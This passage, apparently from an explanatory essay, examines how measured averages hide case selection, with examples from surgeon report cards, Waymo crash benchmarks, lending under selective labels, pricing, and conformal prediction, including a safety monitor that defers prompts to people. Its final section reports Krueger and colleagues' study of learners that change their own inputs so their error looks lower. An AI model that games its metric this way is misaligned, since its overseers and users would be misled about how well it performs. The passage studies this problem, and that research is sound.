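The test can also hide differences between topics. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives a group-conditional guarantee, which must hold separately within each named group of questions, but notes that such a guarantee does not determine how many claims remain. A medical assistant could satisfy it by deleting every answer about rare diseases, and only a separate answer rate for those questions would reveal this.

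## Surgeons and self-driving cars judged on averages that depend on case choice

In December 1990, New York State's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. The department added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both kinds of rate in November of that year. Supporters hoped these report cards would help patients find good surgeons and push the others to improve. But surgeons could also lower their published rates by declining the patients most likely to die, much as the parcel company can lower its miss rate by giving city-centre customers no estimate.

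Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, which would remove this incentive if the adjustment were complete. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains why it may not be. Surgeons usually know more about a patient's condition than any database records. A few unexpected deaths can also put a surgeon at the bottom of a ranking, and results are hardest to predict for very ill patients. Weak surgeons have a further reason to prefer healthy patients, because their results on these patients look almost as good as the best surgeons' results. In one survey the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

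### Healthier patients in surgery

Dranove and colleagues used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, on about 970,000 bypass patients and 1.77 million heart attack patients. They measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before admission, and compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania with the trend in other states. Heart attack patients served as a check because hospitals have little choice about whom they admit in an emergency. The table shows the change in average prior-year hospital cost between 1990 and 1994.

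| | New York and Pennsylvania | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | All states except New York and Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |

Heart attack patients became more costly everywhere at about the same rate, but bypass patients became clearly healthier in the two states with report cards. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that bypass patients' prior illness had a relative decline of about 4% to 5%.

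Patients were also choosing hospitals, which makes selection by surgeons hard to isolate, as Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out. Dranove and colleagues found that teaching hospitals treated a growing share of the more severely ill patients, one of the benefits supporters had hoped for. But a patient who moves from one New York hospital to another doesn't change the average for New York, so this sorting cannot explain the decline in the table.

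### Deaths after surgery and deaths after a heart attack

Other researchers had concluded that the report cards greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues cite two New York studies, Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998), that found lower mortality after bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues found the same thing when they applied similar methods to their own data. They then looked at all heart attack patients, including those who did not have surgery. The table gives the estimated effect of the report cards on deaths within a year, in percentage points, under two assumptions about when New York's report cards began to matter.

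| Patients | Effective from 1991 | Effective from 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | −1.17 | −1.02 |
| Had a heart attack | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Had a heart attack and a hospital stay in the year before | +0.35 | +0.82 |

The falls among surgical patients are statistically clear, but among heart attack patients only the 0.82-point rise is. The evidence of harm is stronger for other outcomes. Among heart attack patients with a recent hospital stay, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.1 points. The average for all heart attack patients in 1994 was 9.4%. Healthier patients had slightly fewer such readmissions, and hospital spending rose for both groups.

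Overall, a heart attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1%, but the whole increase was among patients without a recent hospital stay. For the sicker patients, who had a recent stay, the chance hardly changed relative to all other states but fell by about one percentage point relative to the three neighbouring states.

A lower death rate among surgical patients could reflect either better surgery or healthier patients. The heart attack data avoid this problem but have other weaknesses. Only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had had a heart attack, so surgery may have improved for the rest. The estimated harm is also large relative to the change in treatment. Sicker patients' use of angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery without bypass surgery, fell by only 1.5 to 1.7 points, less than the rise in readmissions.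 Dranove and colleagues point to other possible causes of the harm, including treatment delays, which appear in their data, and changes in care that the data don't capture. They stress that they studied only the first few years, before surgeons had much time to improve or leave the field.

The evidence that surgeons selected healthier patients is therefore stronger than the evidence that the report cards did harm overall. Selection is enough to make the published death rate an unreliable measure of improvement.

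### Crash rates matched to place and time

A robotaxi company's crash rate also depends on which miles it drives. *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), a paper from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, reports that drivers on Memphis's surface streets are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers on Boston's. The national average overstates the risk in Boston about threefold, so a fleet of ordinary human drivers who worked only in Boston would seem to have cut fatal crashes by two thirds.

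Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe Waymo's method for avoiding this error. They divide human driving into slices, such as small areas of a city or periods of the day, and calculate the human crash rate in each. They then combine those rates using the robotaxi fleet's mileage:

matched human rate = sum over slices of (fleet's share of miles × human crash rate)

For example, Waymo says that human drivers cover 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., while its own fleet drives about four times that share, or 6%. Suppose the human crash rate in those hours is four times the rate at other times. The human average is then 0.985 × 1 + 0.015 × 4 = 1.045 times the rate at other times. If humans drove the same hours as the fleet, their average would be 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 4 = 1.18 times that rate, which is 13% higher than their actual average.

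Chen and colleagues used 21.9 million miles of driving without a human behind the wheel and areas averaging 1.27 square kilometres. In San Francisco, matching on place raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. They had hourly traffic data only for San Francisco, where the change from matching on time of day ranged from a 2% decrease to a 16% increase.

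The direction of the adjustment can change as a service grows. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that during early tests in San Francisco, the cars drove in areas with below-average crash rates. After the commercial launch, the human crash rate where they drove was over 30% above the county average. A comparison that ignored where the cars drove would have made the early cars look safer than they were and the later ones more dangerous.

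The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, matches Waymo's cars with human drivers on place, hour and day of the week together. It covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Matching raised the benchmark human crash rate to between 1.41 and 1.71 times the overall human rate. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the matched benchmark, 86% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. Without the matching, the 82% reduction would have been about 69% to 75%.

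These researchers work for Waymo, so an outside check is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read individual crash reports and counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 68% fewer such crashes for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo's public safety page covers the most recent mileage, but Waymo does not yet adjust that page's comparison with human drivers for time of day.

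| Source | Driverless miles | Human driving matched on | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | small area, hour and day | 82% |
| Waymo's safety page | 271 million, to June 2026 | small area | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | urban area and year | 81% |

Teoh and colleagues combined all human driving in four urban areas, so their result could partly reflect how Waymo divided its miles among them. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's 2024 mileage in its three main cities gives a reduction in police-reportable crashes of about 66% instead of 68%, so the choice of cities made little difference. But nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Waymo replies that an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is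 also 82%.

### Stated limits and hidden ones

Waymo's figures cover only surface streets in a few cities with little snow. The comparison with human drivers isn't misleading, because Waymo states this restriction and removes human freeway driving from the benchmark. Officials in a city with harsh winters can see that the figures contain almost no evidence about snow. Waymo also publishes its mileage for each small area, so outside researchers can repeat the matching between its driving and the human benchmark.

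Restricting where a system operates may also be the safest choice while it is still learning. The restriction misleads people only when someone compares the resulting average with one from a different mix of cases, or leaves out the information needed to notice the difference. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other American robotaxi companies must report crashes but don't publish their mileage. Without the mileage, outsiders can't calculate these companies' crash rates, let alone compare them with those of human drivers.

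The New York report cards had a similar gap because they left out patients whom surgeons turned away. A surgeon who openly specialised in low-risk patients would have been easier to judge. But even when a self-driving service is open about its limits, people outside its service area get no ride. A safety figure should therefore come with the share of demand the system serves, which for the parcel company is the answer rate.

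### Reweighting to a reference mix

Chen and colleagues change the human average to fit the fleet's driving. The same calculation can also work in the other direction, by changing the system's average to fit a fixed reference mix:

adjusted loss = sum over groups of (reference share × system's loss in the group)

The parcel company's surcharge cut the share of hard city-centre parcels to 21% and the average loss to 5%. Reweighting the losses to the original half-and-half mix gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%, the same average as before the surcharge.

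Matching the benchmark to the new mix would also show that the company has not improved, because its old policy would have a 5% loss on those parcels too. But only reweighting to the original mix gives the loss that all the original customers would face. For a robotaxi company, the equivalent figure is the number of crashes its cars would have if they drove everyone's miles, including those on icy roads. Reweighting can't estimate that figure if the cars have never driven on ice.

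A small group can also make the adjusted figure very imprecise. With 211 hard parcels out of 1,000, the estimate of 10.5% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the surcharge left only ten hard parcels and two of them missed their windows, the estimate would still be about 10.5%, but its standard error would be 6.3 points. One more miss would raise the estimate by five points.

Someone must also choose the reference mix. The company's customers before the surcharge are a natural choice for measuring the surcharge's effect. A new competitor has no earlier mix, and its rank could depend on which reasonable mix is chosen.

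### Guarantees for each group and each action

Reweighting corrects an average after the fact, whereas a group-conditional guarantee applies to each group separately, so easy groups can't offset hard ones. If the target miss rate for city-centre parcels is 5%, an actual rate of 20% breaks the guarantee no matter how punctual suburban deliveries are. To meet the target, the company has to widen its city-centre delivery windows or improve its forecasts.

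If the groups don't overlap, the company can run a separate conformal controller for each. With the settings used earlier, the bound for a group is 5% plus 301 divided by the number of parcels in that group. After 500 city-centre parcels, the bound is about 65%. After 211, it is over 100%, which is too high to guarantee anything. If the surcharge drives away every city-centre customer, the company meets the guarantee without having to do anything for that group.

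Ramalingam and colleagues extend the controller to groups that overlap, such as city-centre parcels and Friday parcels. Each group has its own number, and a parcel's window depends on the sum of the numbers for its groups. Only those numbers change after a hit or a miss. They prove that the gap between actual and intended misses in any group grows no faster than √T, where T counts all rounds, including those outside the group. If the constant in this bound were 1, the gap after 10,000 parcels could be 100 misses. That is 2 percentage points for a group of 5,000, but it allows any miss rate in a group of 100. The gap grew much more slowly in their experiments, so the method may do better on small groups than the theorem guarantees. Adding threshold-calibrated coverage within each group would also rule out a mixture of whole-day and empty windows there.

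Groups can also be defined by what the system decides. An action-conditional guarantee, such as the one in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, holds separately for each action, so many safe actions can't mask the failures of a rare but dangerous one. Without it, a robot that is parked most of the time could have a low average failure rate even if it often fails when it moves. In a hospital that chooses between medicine and surgery, the system would state the minimum utility it expects each patient to reach. Among patients given medicine, and separately among those given surgery, the outcome must reach the stated minimum with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated failure rate.

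This is harder than giving a guarantee for fixed groups, because the system's decisions determine who is in each group. Making the system more cautious about surgery changes which patients have it, and therefore the risk among them. The paper describes a case in which a specialised action is best for a few easy inputs and bad for the rest, while a default action is moderately good for all. Uncertainty near the boundary can make the method choose the default even for inputs that the specialised action would suit.

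New York's report cards measured something similar, but only for surgery, by giving the death rate among patients who had it. Surgeons could improve that rate by operating on fewer very ill patients. An action-conditional guarantee is stronger because it also covers patients who do not have surgery. But a hospital could still satisfy it by stating a very low minimum for those patients. The method tries to prevent this by maximizing the average stated minimum, so any report of the guarantee has to include that average.

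### Difficulty that nobody recorded

All of these remedies need a record of which cases are hard. Suppose half of the city-centre flats have a concierge who helps couriers get in, and deliveries miss their windows 10% of the time at those flats and 30% of the time at the rest. The average is 20%, as before, but the company records only the district. If a surcharge drives away only the customers without a concierge, the recorded city-centre rate falls from 20% to 10%. Reweighting to equal numbers of city-centre and suburban parcels then gives 5.5% instead of 10.5%, even though deliveries to the remaining customers are no more reliable than before.

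A group-conditional guarantee for the city centre would have the same flaw, because its group contains only the easier flats. Under an action-conditional guarantee, the lower miss rate among two-hour windows would count as real progress. Dranove and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. A report card can accurately record that a patient has diabetes, but surgeons whose patients have more severe diabetes will still appear to have worse results.

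The study's measure of illness, hospital costs in the previous year, is also crude. About 70% of the heart attack patients had no such costs, so the measure can't distinguish among them. If surgeons also avoided patients for reasons that don't appear in hospital bills, the true shift towards healthier patients was larger than the estimate.

Comparisons of self-driving cars with human drivers often lack data on the human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This may be because Waymo's cars drive more on slow roads, but nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to correct for this.

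To explain away Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, unrecorded differences would have to make its trips about 5.6 times safer than human trips in the same area at the same hour. The recorded differences in place and time changed the benchmark by a factor of at most 1.71, and they made Waymo's trips riskier. Unrecorded differences could change the size of the reduction, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. The surgical results are much less secure, because a modest change in the mix of patients could explain the fall of about one percentage point in deaths after surgery.

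Dranove and colleagues call for research on whether report cards would work better if they covered everyone admitted with a particular illness, such as a heart attack, instead of only patients who had a particular operation. Refusing to operate on a patient would then no longer keep that patient's death out of the hospital's results, even if nobody had recorded what made the case difficult. Such a report card is possible because hospitals and insurers can follow patients whether or not a surgeon operates on them.

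## A lender that learns nothing about the applicants it refuses

A lender usually can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because it sees repayment or default only after making a loan. If it wrongly decides that a group of applicants is too risky, refusing them produces no evidence that the decision was wrong.

Suppose a lender accepts a default rate of up to 5%. It makes 25 trial loans to each group of applicants and stops lending to any group with three or more defaults. A group with a true default rate of 4% is worth lending to, but about 8% of such groups will fail the trial by chance. If there are 100 of these groups, with 1,000 applicants each, the lender stops lending to about eight of them. It then refuses the remaining 7,800 applicants in those eight groups, of whom about 7,500 would have repaid.

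The lender's recorded losses stay on target. It makes about 92,000 loans, and about 4% of them default. If each refusal counts as a round with no loss, the average loss is 3.7%.

The lender corrects the opposite mistake, accepting a group that defaults too often, because it keeps lending to that group and sees the defaults. A group with a true default rate of 8% passes the trial 68% of the time, but over the next 500 loans it will have about 40 defaults, when the target allows 25.

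Lengthening the trial to 100 loans, with the same 12% cut-off, would mean that fewer than one in 1,000 of the good groups failed it. But the lender would then have about 20 defaults, instead of five, from a group with a 20% default rate.

A conformal controller run separately for each group might also restart lending to a group after it has stopped. If refusals count as rounds with no loss, each refusal moves the control value slightly toward lending, until the controller lends again, however high the group's default rate. If everyone in a group defaults, the controller still lends to about 5% of them in the long run, because 19 refusals offset one default. If only loans count as rounds, the control value never changes after lending stops, so lending never resumes.

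### Apple tasting and selective labels

Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting. A learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple, and finds out whether it was rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as another example, since users rarely check the emails a filter removes.

How much this feedback hurts a lender depends on which outcome is rare. Suppose there are infinitely many types of applicant and exactly one type defaults. A lender that accepts everyone until the first default, and then refuses that type, makes only one mistake. Now suppose exactly one type repays. If the lender could see every outcome, it could refuse everyone until it learned which type repays, and again make only one mistake. With apple-tasting feedback, a lender that does this sees no outcomes for the applicants it refuses, so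 it never learns which type repays and may refuse good applicants forever.

Lending to some applicants at random lets the lender discover good applicants it would otherwise refuse, but it also produces bad loans. If the lender accepts 1% of 10,000 applicants at random, it makes up to about 100 bad loans. It also refuses the good type up to about 100 times, on average, before a random loan reveals the mistake. The total of 200 matches a bound that Helmbold and colleagues proved in 2000, which is 2√T here for T applicants. Raman and colleagues prove that when some rule in the learner's set predicts every outcome correctly, the smallest achievable number of mistakes is either constant, proportional to √T or proportional to T. With full feedback, the √T case does not occur. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that can also choose the order in which they judge the items.

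Regret in this theory counts the good applicants the lender refused, so it would show which groups the lender was wrong to refuse. But the lender can't calculate regret from its own records. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, describes the cost of a refusal as unknowable and sets it to zero.

Outcomes recorded only after one kind of decision are called selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation. The simplest response is to train a model only on accepted cases, but this can fail. In one example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), which also covers borrowers who change in response to a lending rule, the model accepts only cases that turn out well, so retraining on them pushes its parameter to the most extreme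 value allowed.

Lenders often use "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from accepted applicants. If the lender has wrongly stopped lending to a group, extrapolating from the 25 trial loans would give a default rate of at least 12% and seem to justify the decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that standard corrections for biased samples often don't work here, even when the records contain all the relevant information.

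### When it pays to stop for good

A lender that permanently stops lending to a creditworthy group may still be following the best policy for its profits. Wei studies a single group of applicants who have the same unknown chance of repaying. If c is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even, a repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default loses c and a refusal earns nothing.

Suppose c is 80%, and the group's repayment rate is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. The next loan has a 75% chance of repayment, so it loses 0.05 on average. But if the group's rate is 90%, each later loan earns 0.1 on average. If the lender values each applicant's reward 1% less than the previous one's, those later loans are worth about 10 in total, so a few trial loans are worthwhile.

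Wei proves that when future rewards count for less than immediate ones, the best policy is to lend only while the estimated repayment rate is above a threshold. The threshold starts below the break-even rate and rises as outcomes accumulate. Once the estimate falls below the threshold, the lender stops lending, sees no more outcomes, and so never starts again. Some creditworthy groups will be refused this way through bad luck.

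If the lender instead maximizes its average reward over an infinite future, it must accept applicants with some positive probability, whatever it has seen. The two results differ because a finite number of losing loans does not change an average over an infinite future. A real lender discounts future profits, so its own interests do not guarantee it will keep exploring.

### A price that reveals nothing about demand

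Learning can also stop while a company is still making sales. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who offers a price to one customer at a time, a problem motivated partly by the pricing of consumer loans. In their main example, one of two demand curves is correct:

chance of a sale = 1.4 − 0.9 × price

chance of a sale = 0.8 − 0.3 × price

The best price is 0.78 for the first curve and 1.33 for the second. A price of 1 is uninformative because both curves give a 50% chance of a sale at that price, so neither a sale nor a refusal helps the seller tell them apart.

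Suppose the seller always picks the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer. When it believes the second curve has a two-thirds chance of being right, that price is exactly 1. This belief stays the same whether or not the next customer buys, so the seller offers the same price forever. It correctly forecasts that half of customers will buy, so its forecasting errors would not reveal that it earns 6% to 8% less than it could.

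The seller can end up at this belief even if it starts with a different one. Harrison and colleagues prove that, when the demand curves are straight lines, the belief can approach the sticking point but never cross it. If the seller starts out thinking the two curves are equally likely, their formula implies that it always gets stuck when the second curve is correct and gets stuck half the time when the first is correct.

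A small amount of deliberate experimentation prevents this. A seller stuck at a price of 1 loses the profit from about 144 of 2,000 customers. In simulations, a seller that switched to a price of 0.5 whenever its belief was near the sticking point lost the profit from only about four. This result holds only if the uninformative price is not the best one under either curve. *Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (2019) explains that if it could be the best, the seller has to give up profit to find out, and the worst-case regret of any policy grows at least as fast as √T.

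### The turn-off effect in cautious control

Control engineers have known about a similar problem for decades. Suppose an autopilot doesn't know how strongly a ship responds to its rudder. A cautious controller makes a smaller correction when its estimate of this response is uncertain. In its simplest form, the rule is

correction = (estimate² / (estimate² + variance)) × correction if the estimate were exact

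With an estimate of 1 and a variance of 1, the controller makes half the full correction, and with a variance of 9 it makes a tenth. But small rudder movements reveal little about how the ship responds. If the response is changing, perhaps because the ship is taking on cargo, the variance grows and the corrections become even smaller. Engineers still call this effect turn-off, the name Wittenmark used in *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that it can prevent learning entirely. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a course from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, recommends cautious controllers only for systems whose properties are nearly constant.

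The usual remedy, called dual control, chooses actions partly for the information they provide. Wittenmark (2002) explains in *Adaptive dual control* that the best such controller is generally too hard to compute, so many practical versions add small probing movements to a cautious controller. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives an exact solution for systems with a single input. This controller adds random movements only when it has too little data.

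### Conformal methods with limited feedback

The conformal methods in earlier sections are mostly told the true answer after every round. Several algorithms from 2026 need less information. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, the learner sees the true label only if its prediction set contains it. After a miss, the learner still knows that any subset of that set would also have missed.

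Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, assume that the learner sees only whether its chosen set succeeded and what it cost. For example, a ride-sharing platform asks several drivers whether they are free, and the algorithm learns only whether the passenger got a ride. Asking more drivers makes a ride more likely but disturbs more people. The algorithm keeps a number that sets how much it values success relative to cost. It raises this number after each failure and lowers it after each success, then chooses the option with the lowest

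estimated cost − value of success × estimated chance of success

The algorithm explores by using optimistic estimates. The fewer times it has tried an option, the more it raises the estimated chance of success and lowers the estimated cost. When the value of success reaches an upper limit, the algorithm chooses every option, and when that value falls to zero, it chooses none.

The success rate approaches its target on any sequence of data. With an 80% target and costs between 0 and 1, the bound allows an error of about 5 percentage points over 10,000 rounds and 0.5 points over a million. The efficiency guarantee holds only in stable conditions, where the total cost exceeds that of the best policy meeting the target by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When the success rate is too high, the algorithm lowers it to the target, if necessary by asking no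 drivers at all, which doesn't help the passenger.

In one experiment, an image classifier could return its top 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 labels, or none. At first the right label was always in the top five. It then fell to 80th place or lower, so only the full set contained it. The algorithm quickly returned to its 80% target by using the full set often. A standard alternative, which capped the value of success and ignored further failures at the cap, kept using five labels for much longer because they had worked well before.

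Optimism can be expensive for a lender. With two options and 10,000 rounds, the paper's formula adds 89 percentage points to a group's estimated repayment rate after 25 loans, so three defaults among those loans would not make the lender refuse the group. But if the lender refused a group only when this optimistic rate fell below 95%, it would need about 4,000 loans to reject a group with a 12% default rate.

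Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a harder case in which the learner can either make a prediction or ask for the true label, but not both. This setting fits a safety monitor that either classifies a prompt itself or sends it to a person. Their algorithm, OCPQ, asks for the label in a random fraction T^(−1/3) of rounds. From each label, it calculates how every threshold for building prediction sets would have performed, and it weights this result to represent the rounds in which it did not ask.

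OCPQ uses about 460 labels over 10,000 rounds and about 10,000 over a million. Its guarantee holds for any data fixed in advance but is loose. With 32 thresholds and a coverage setting of 90%, expected coverage is at least 68% after 10,000 rounds and 85% after a million. Regret grows with T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, and no algorithm can do better in general. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) classes apple tasting as an easier problem, with regret that grows with √T. A lender's trial loan can earn money as well as provide information, whereas requesting a label produces no prediction. Skalse and colleagues give no general limit on set size, because an opponent could always make the correct label the one the classifier rates least likely.

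One test of OCPQ used prompts with 14 possible safety labels, including adversarial prompts that cut the classifier's accuracy from 79% to 59%. OCPQ received labels for about 5% of prompts. Gibbs and Candès's method, which received every label, gave modestly smaller label sets at similar coverage. With finer thresholds, OCPQ's average set on the adversarial prompts fell from 5.75 labels to 2.99, while coverage fell from 77.6% to 72.1%.

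### What logged decisions can show about other decisions

A learner that sees the outcome of every action it takes can still be misled by its records about the actions it rarely takes. Suppose half of 10,000 applicants have steady jobs and default on large loans 2% of the time, while the rest default 20% of the time. The lender gives large loans to a random 50% of the applicants with steady jobs and a random 1% of the others. It makes 2,550 large loans and sees about 60 defaults, a rate of 2.4%. If it gave everyone a large loan, the rate would be 11%.

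The lender can correct for this by dividing each default by the probability that it would make that loan. The 50 defaults among steady workers then count double, and the ten among other applicants count 100 times each. The total is 1,100 out of 10,000, or 11%. This estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, because it depends heavily on those ten defaults.

If the lender had given no large loans to the second half, there would be no defaults to reweight, and its records would be compatible with a default rate of 0% or 100% among those applicants. Logged decisions therefore support conclusions about a different decision only in cases where the lender had some chance of making it, unless we assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. Wei cites work by Kilbertus and colleagues showing that a lender with a fixed cut-off may leave its successors unable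 to find the best policy, while one that explores at random does not.

In *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this correction to prediction sets. They ask how often the set for each action would have contained the outcome if that action had been taken in every round. In one simulation, Gibbs and Candès's method met its 90% target on the recorded outcomes, but its sets for a rarely chosen action would have covered only about 42% of outcomes. The table shows results from a separate simulation with five actions and a 90% target. The last column gives the difference from the target for the worst action, in percentage points.

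| Method | Recorded coverage | Width relative to ideal sets | Coverage error for the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs and Candès's method | 90.0% | 72% | 23.3 |
| Weighted by probability | 96.9% | 101% | 2.5 |
| Weighted, with an outcome model | 97.0% | 102% | 2.1 |
| Ideal sets | 97.3% | 100% | 0.03 |

The unweighted method looks best on both recorded coverage and width, the two measures that revealed the flaw in the alternating predictor. Its sets are narrow because it learned about each action mostly from cases in which someone had chosen that action.

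The guarantee for the weighted methods requires every action to have a minimum probability in every round and the records to include everything that influenced the choice. The error bound shrinks with the square root of the product of the number of rounds and this minimum probability, so 10,000 rounds with a 1% minimum give about as much information as 100 observations of the rarest action. Optimistic exploration like that of Gollapudi and colleagues doesn't meet the minimum-probability requirement, because it picks one option with certainty instead of choosing at random.

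The probabilities also have to be right. When Qiao and colleagues used badly wrong probabilities, weighting alone had an error of 25 points, no better than the unweighted method. Adding an outcome model kept the error to 3 points. On data from a fashion website, where selection caused little bias, weighting made almost no difference.

Loan decisions can vary in useful ways without a deliberate experiment. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the random assignment of applications to loan officers, since a lenient officer may accept an applicant whom a strict one would refuse. This can't help with applicants whom every officer refuses.

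### The cost of exploration and who pays it

Suppose the lender has 20 bad groups, with a 12% default rate, as well as the 100 good ones. After a trial of 25 loans per group, it closes about 12 of the bad groups and eight of the good ones. It then makes 100 more loans to randomly chosen applicants in each closed group. It should expect about four defaults in a good group and 12 in a bad one, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

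In Wei's units, with a break-even default rate of 5%, a loan earns 0.01 on average in the good groups and loses 0.07 in the bad ones. The experiment therefore costs the lender about 76 units, the equivalent of 80 defaults. If it reopens the eight good groups and each has 1,000 applicants a year, it gains about 80 units a year. With only 100 applicants a year in each group, it would need nearly ten years to recover the cost, so a lender has the least reason to explore small groups.

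The experiment could also damage some borrowers' credit, because about 176 of the 2,000 loans would default. But without it, the lender would keep refusing about 7,700 people a year who would have repaid, counting only the eight good groups. The lender's accounts show the losses from experimental loans but leave out most of the harm from refusing these people. A long-run loss bound has the same bias, because the experimental loans raise the recorded default rate and refusals never do. Random exploration may be unacceptable in other settings. For example, a judge who released defendants at random to learn who would reoffend would put other people at risk.

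A lender that reports its average loss should therefore also report how many outcomes it has observed in each group, and how recently. With three defaults in 25 loans, the 95% confidence interval for the true default rate is about 2.5% to 31%. A reader who knew that the lender had refused 975 people based on those 25 loans would see that the evidence for refusing them was weak.

The second figure to report is the exploration rate, the probability that the lender accepts someone its rule would otherwise refuse. The lender also has to report this rate separately for each group, since an overall rate of 1% could be zero in every closed group. Both figures can still mislead if loan officers pick the most promising applicants for the experiment instead of choosing at random. The group would then have plenty of recorded outcomes, but its measured default rate would be too low.

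## A recommender that changes its users to make them easier to predict

Recommender systems predict what each user will click or watch and choose content accordingly. Users who get poor recommendations may leave and stop producing data. Those who stay may come to like what the system shows them. Either change can lower the system's prediction error.

Suppose a news app has 1,000 users. It wrongly predicts the next click 10% of the time for 800 of them and 50% of the time for the other 200, who have unusual tastes. The overall error rate is 18%. If the 200 leave, it falls to 10%. If all 200 stay but 100 of them adopt the majority's tastes, it falls to 14%. The app hasn't become better at predicting unusual tastes in either case.

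*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this effect, a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. The shift can affect who uses a service or what a given user likes. Reweighting the data to match the original audience can sometimes correct for users leaving, but not for changes in their tastes. Some shifts are welcome, such as when a collision warning makes the collisions it predicts less common.

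### A prediction test with a shortcut

Krueger and colleagues built a small test to find out which training methods exploit such shifts. In each round, a learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average. The second number always has variance 1. The first has variance σ², unless the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number in the previous round, in which case the first number is exactly zero.

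The expected squared error for each number is its variance plus the square of the prediction, so the intended solution is to predict zero for both. Raising the second prediction to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error in every round, but it removes σ² from the error in the next round. A learner that keeps doing this lowers its long-run average error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, the intended solution has an expected error of 2 per round. Raising the second prediction every round gives an expected error of about 2.25 in the first round and 1.25 in each later one, so the learner's total expected error is lower by the end of the second round.

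Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Each update depends only on the error in the current round, which is lowest when both predictions are zero.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way to tune a learner's settings. This method trains many learners at once. At regular intervals it ranks them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners only by their error in the last round of each interval. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 in the second-to-last round had an easier number to predict in the last one, so it tended to rank well and be copied. With large populations, learners often ended up using the shortcut. Short intervals also made this more likely, because selection happened more often.

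Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve measured performance. It is revealed if the training process would teach that behaviour more often than chance, given enough data and capacity, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In this test, the incentive to use the shortcut was always present, but it was hidden under gradient descent and revealed under population-based training, even though both used the same error measure.

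A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data or capacity, so good behaviour in a complicated setting doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues kept their tests simple for this reason.

### Cooperating with a past choice

In a second test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its current reward by 0.5 but lowers its next one by 1. Always cooperating gives an average reward of 0, while always defecting gives −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

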